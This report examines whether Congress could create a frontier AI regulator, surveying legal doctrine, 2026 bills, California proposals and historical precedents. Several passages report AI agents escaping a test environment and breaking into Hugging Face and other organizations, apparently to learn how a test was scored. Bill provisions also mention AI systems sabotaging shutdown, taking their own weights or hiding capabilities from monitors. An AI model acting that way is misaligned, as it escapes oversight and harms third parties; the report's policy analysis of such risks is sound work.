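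A supermajority rule stops a President from winning votes by dismissing opponents only if it counts seats rather than members present. If four of five seats must approve a license, a President who dismisses the two opposition members cannot get one approved by the remaining three. He can still block every license by leaving fewer than four members in office. Even without dismissals, the Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members, has often deadlocked along party lines.

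Deadlock at an AI commission would keep a model off the market if the developer needed approval before release, but would let it through if the developer could release it unless the commission objected. Congress chose the second rule for drugs in 1938, and thalidomide came close to general sale under it. A statute could require a supermajority to weaken a safety rule but only a simple majority to issue an emergency order, although lawyers would then argue over which category a decision belonged in.

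Senate confirmation gives a commission a small advantage over an agency with one head. Federal law often lets a President fill a vacant agency head's post with an acting official for months, but it generally does not allow acting members on independent commissions. However, confirmation offers little protection when the President's party controls the Senate, and it gives senators no power to stop a dismissal.

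None of these tools restores what *Slaughter* removed. They can force a President to explain a decision, win another vote or wait, which gives courts and the public time to respond. But Terry Moe blamed this kind of procedure for making agencies ineffective. An AI commission that needs a bipartisan supermajority and months of public comment to act could be safe from political misuse but too slow to stop a dangerous release.

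### Why the statute would have to be specific

Courts can also reduce a regulator's powers. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court applied the same principle to the President in *Cook*, where it interpreted the word "cause" without accepting his view of it.

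Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, as the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch urged the Court to use this doctrine more often because Presidents now control the commissions. He also wanted the Court to enforce more strictly the rule that Congress may not give away its power to make law, though other justices have been reluctant to apply that rule.

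These rulings weaken the strategy of giving an existing agency a broad AI mandate and letting it work out the details. If a law only directed the Commerce Department to "promote safe AI", a developer could plausibly argue that Congress had not authorized the department to block a model's release. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly and specify which models the law covers, what evidence developers must submit, and whether the agency may demand access to a model before release.

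Congress also needs to be careful about how a new commission imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A new regulator's large penalties would be less open to this challenge if Congress let it seek them in federal court, although that takes longer.

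Precise wording risks becoming outdated because AI changes faster than Congress amends laws. A definition based on a fixed amount of computing power could soon cover ordinary models or miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may expressly let an agency give meaning to a term within stated limits. A statute could therefore set the first threshold and allow the regulator to change it after finding that models above or below it pose particular dangers. Judges would still check that the regulator stayed within those limits, but they would have to respect the discretion Congress gave it.

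## Whether and when a frontier AI regulator could emerge

By early December 2026, Congress had not created a regulator for frontier AI or given any existing agency clear power to stop a dangerous model. Some of the conditions that had led to earlier agencies were in place. The government had a small testing office, members of Congress had written several detailed plans, and AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers. But the break-ins had caused no known deaths, and the President opposed binding rules.

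### Break-ins without casualties

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were running as agents, which can take actions such as running code and using websites without a person directing each step. They escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

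At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei then called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

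Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, two House members cited the incident when they introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reported. By September, dozens of members were promoting their own proposals.

AI incidents had still caused far less visible harm than the disasters that led to new laws. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the Grand Canyon collision killed 128. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the AI incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They were closer to the Cambridge Analytica affair, or to the unapproved gene-cloning experiment in San Francisco that led to a Senate hearing in 1977 but no law. A near miss can be enough to produce a law, as thalidomide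 shows, but in 1962 Americans had seen photographs of children injured by the drug abroad.

The AI incidents came in quick succession, which may matter more than the size of any one of them, as it did with the midair collisions before Congress created the FAA.

People might not recognize an AI disaster when it happened. By OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face attack took place on July 11–13, but the company did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. In November, a series of technical failures halted US air travel and disrupted Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase services. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), the top homeland security official blamed aging computers, not cyberattacks. It was obvious in 1956 that two airliners had collided, but if a power grid failed, investigators might need weeks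 to establish whether AI was the cause, and public attention could have moved on by then.

### CAISI and new powers for existing agencies

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, is the obvious starting point for a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already cooperate with it, but Congress has never authorized it by statute.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the main duties for companies with more than $500 million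 in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model:

- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft set the bar at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm had to be foreseeable and come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight.
- Every six months they would hire licensed auditors, who could examine their records and systems.
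- Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors divided the draft by committee jurisdiction because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Science Committee approved 11 of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This method makes it easy to claim progress, because the committee could approve research programs while the disputed safety rules waited elsewhere.

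Those rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 and the House sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

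On November 19, another bipartisan group released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), did not name the official who would hold that authority.

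The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill from July, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary could act if an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, gained unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Officials could start with a smaller step, such as ordering the company to cut the model's computing power.

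According to Anadolu Agency, the Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it offers the AI system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill therefore might not cover a new model still in internal testing, although the July attack began in a test. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by covering development and internal use.

### A new department

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a much larger change, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill, unveiled on September 23, would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department had rules in place. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some violations could bring 20 years in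 prison.

The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence. One definition in the summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer could argue that this wording is too vague to follow, and a regulator could argue that some existing models already meet it. Congress would need to settle the definition in the statute, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear term.

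Congress did not create a department for a new technology in any of the ten cases. It assembled the Department of Homeland Security from existing agencies, but a Department of AI would start with little more than CAISI. The bill's pause would at least give the industry a reason to want the department funded and staffed, because companies could not resume work until it opened.

Other members have suggested independent agencies modeled on existing regulators. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited the regulators of nuclear energy and aviation. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an agency with enforcement powers like the FDA's, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

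### Investigators without a regulator

A smaller proposal would copy the National Transportation Safety Board. On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority.

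Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had proposed a more independent version in September. The President would appoint the board's five members with the Senate's consent. The board could subpoena evidence and would collect anonymous reports of near misses (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*).

Either board would improve on the present arrangement, in which AI companies largely investigate their own breaches. A board is probably also the easiest of these bodies to create, since it threatens no company's product and takes little from other agencies. But the transportation board can send its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules, while an AI board would have no equivalent regulator. Its reports could help make the case for creating one, as the National Commission on Product Safety did.

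### The White House accord and California's plan

President Donald Trump has relied on voluntary commitments. At the end of September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

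On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to review AI's risks and existing law, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies, but they can easily ignore it, as Tom Ridge's experience after September 11 shows.

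California already has a binding AI law, Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, although the reporting rule mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend some of the same measures (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

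The agencies' November report proposed state safety standards, independent testing, and power to limit recursive self-improvement. State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to block it (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). These proposals need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with the legislature on it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies*.

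### Who could stop a model

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | New Department of AI | Before deployment, by refusing approval |
| Great American AI Act draft | Relies mainly on audits and fines, with CAISI in charge | After violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Official not named in the announcement | Serious and immediate danger |
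| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control or serious harm |
| Investigation boards | Nobody | They report afterwards |
| White House accord | The company | Its own choice |
| California's proposals | State officials, subject to court review | Imminent catastrophe or loss of control |

In October, Anthropic offered Congress another approach, a draft bill under which no agency could halt a model on its own. To halt one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

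Requiring a judge's order before officials act would protect companies from political retaliation, a concern for Anthropic, which the administration had banned from Pentagon contracts. But it could be too slow. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, about as long as the Hugging Face attack lasted. California's plan would let officials act first and argue in court later, which suits a fast-moving danger better but is easier to abuse.

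The federal government has already restricted AI models without a law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the administration forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FDA had used a labeling rule in the same way to seize the elixir in 1937. Both cases show that officials can improvise with existing rules, but export law is meant to control what foreigners receive and may not cover a model that a company uses only within the United States.

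### The votes and the President

In an NBC exit poll for the November 3 midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. Many of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills and local construction than about dangerous models.

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, ending a filibuster would still take four Republican senators. With all members voting, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

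Four Republican senators seem persuadable. Josh Hawley has sponsored AI bills for years, and Ted Cruz has shown interest in Amy Klobuchar's bill on nuclear and biological threats. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, thinks 60 votes are probably available but that 67 would require much weaker rules. Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, suggests adding money for CAISI to a spending or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

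Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". In all eight successful cases, the President wanted a new agency or new powers, so his opposition is probably the largest obstacle until his term ends in January 2029. He may not oppose every measure, however. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he had earlier supported kill switches, and a narrow shutdown bill might appeal to him because his officials would hold the power.

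That same fact could trouble Democrats. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions on chip exports. An independent commission would not solve the problem, because *Slaughter* lets the President dismiss its members.

Competition with China pushes in the opposite direction. Clayton argues that falling behind would be dangerous. He told CNBC that the government had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" and would do the same with AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Congress gave this dual mandate to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 and the FAA in 1958. Foreign rivalry could therefore help produce an AI agency that has to promote the industry as well as restrain it.

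### Committees, states and companies

House Democrats have considered a select committee on AI, similar to the temporary committees both chambers set up after Sputnik. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled it out. By late November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

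The incoming chairs have mixed records on technology agencies. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House Science Committee, sponsored the 2019 bill for a Digital Privacy Agency. Maria Cantwell, expected to chair Senate Commerce, helped block the 2022 privacy act but now has an AI plan that would require incident reports.

The sponsors disagree more about preemption than about the safety rules. The Great American AI Act draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, opposed this (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*), and the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and the SAFE AI Act outline would also let states set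 stricter rules. Allowing stricter state laws would satisfy most Democrats, but it would remove much of what companies and many Republicans want from a federal law.

The companies are inconsistent. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, although the company said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That is a reversal only if the draft is too weak to count as such a law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Altman endorsed a slowdown, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political fund. The fund spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a House primary (Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*).

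### Where the comparison with earlier agencies weakens

Private ownership makes AI harder to regulate than atomic energy was in 1946, when the government owned the reactors. AI companies own the models and know the most about them. The FDA is a better comparison, since it has always regulated private products. But the FDA was already an experienced enforcement agency when Congress gave it power over new drugs, and CAISI lacks that experience.

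AI also changes faster than Congress legislates. In the successful cases, a law followed the usual trigger by a median of 12 months, and a new agency then needs time to hire staff and write rules. Wiblin cites evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If he is right, a law passed on the historical timetable could arrive after the systems it describes are obsolete.

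Frontier AI is hard to define in law. The 2025 bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Congress would have had to approve any change (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, it takes more of it to reach that threshold, so a developer could train a model as capable as today's for less than $100 million and escape the law.

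The most serious difference is that a first AI disaster may be irreversible. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir in 1937, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more, and shutting down models already running on independent servers would be difficult, according to California's report. An engineered disease or an AI system that resisted shutdown could keep doing damage while Congress held hearings.

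The ten cases can't show how Congress would respond to something like that, because in each the damage was limited and Congress could keep working. They are more useful on questions such as whether committee chairs will give up jurisdiction or Presidents will accept new regulators, because those depend on Congress and the White House, which have changed much less than the technology.

### Acting early or waiting

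Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. Waiting for a disaster is a poor way to learn if the first one could be irreversible. Rules written in advance are also likely to be better thought out. The aviation plan Congress adopted in 1958 had been largely complete for a year, whereas Congress merged 22 agencies in a hurry after September 11.

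Others worry that early rules will be wrong and hard to remove. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, made this case in 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He proposed that developers disclose how they design and test their models, that courts handle injuries under existing liability law, and that states hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years while people learn more. His plan works best for harms that victims can prove in court, and would help little with a catastrophe that kills the plaintiffs or bankrupts the company.

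Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, examined the question with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a license based at least partly on the results. They find several reasons why a simple version would suit frontier AI badly:

- A drug is a fixed substance, but a model can change after release, and developers build many products on it. It is hard to say what exactly the regulator would approve.
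- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms or can put reliable probabilities on them, so it is unclear what the experiments should measure.
- Harm may spread from one system or user to others, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it.
- Different companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model, which makes it harder to decide who needs the license.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from lighter forms of regulation and from better testing methods.

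Their second objection is especially strong. A simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, but no comparable test shows that a model is safe. A drug also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act evidently doubt that AI does, since their bill lists hiding capabilities from monitoring systems as a reason for emergency action.

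These arguments weigh heavily against the Sanders-Casar bill's approval requirement, unless one believes, as its sponsors do, that a long pause is better than an uncertain approval. They weigh much less against incident reports, outside audits and emergency stop orders, which officials can use before they know how to certify a model as safe. The reports would also give a later licensing agency some of the evidence it needs. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it would also allow opponents to end a good one by not renewing it.

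### What could happen next

| Possible course | What would make it likely | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress funds CAISI or writes it into law | Leaders want a modest agreement both parties can accept | CAISI language in a spending or defense bill |
| Congress gives a cabinet secretary emergency powers | Trump accepts a shutdown law | Support in the Super Intelligence Force's report; Obernolte and Trahan agree on a text |
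| Trump vetoes a stronger bill | Democrats put state authority and strict audits first | A floor vote with few Republicans in favor; presidential candidates adopt the bill for 2028 |
| California becomes the first real regulator | Congress stays deadlocked | Becerra backs a specific bill; no federal preemption passes |
| Interest fades, as it did with recombinant DNA | The break-ins stop and no one has been hurt | Hearings without committee votes; no select committee in the House rules for January |

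These courses could overlap. For example, a California law could push companies to accept federal rules, as state and local rules pushed scientists to ask for federal ones in 1977.

An AI disaster with many identifiable victims would change the politics fastest. It could win over enough Republicans to override a veto, or change Trump's mind, as George W. Bush changed his about creating a homeland security department. Several bills are already written, so Congress might pass one within months. It would probably strengthen Commerce or Homeland Security first, because both have staff and existing bills name them. A new agency would become more likely if the public blamed one of those departments for ignoring a warning, since Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission after losing trust in it.

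The bill most likely to pass in those months would be the one with finished text and a sponsor on the right committee, even if it didn't match the disaster. The drug effectiveness rule passed after thalidomide is an example. After a cyberattack, members could just as easily pass a licensing plan meant for biological weapons. The sponsors of the FRONTIER and SAFE AI acts can reduce that risk by deciding now which official could stop a model, on what evidence, and how quickly a court would review the order.
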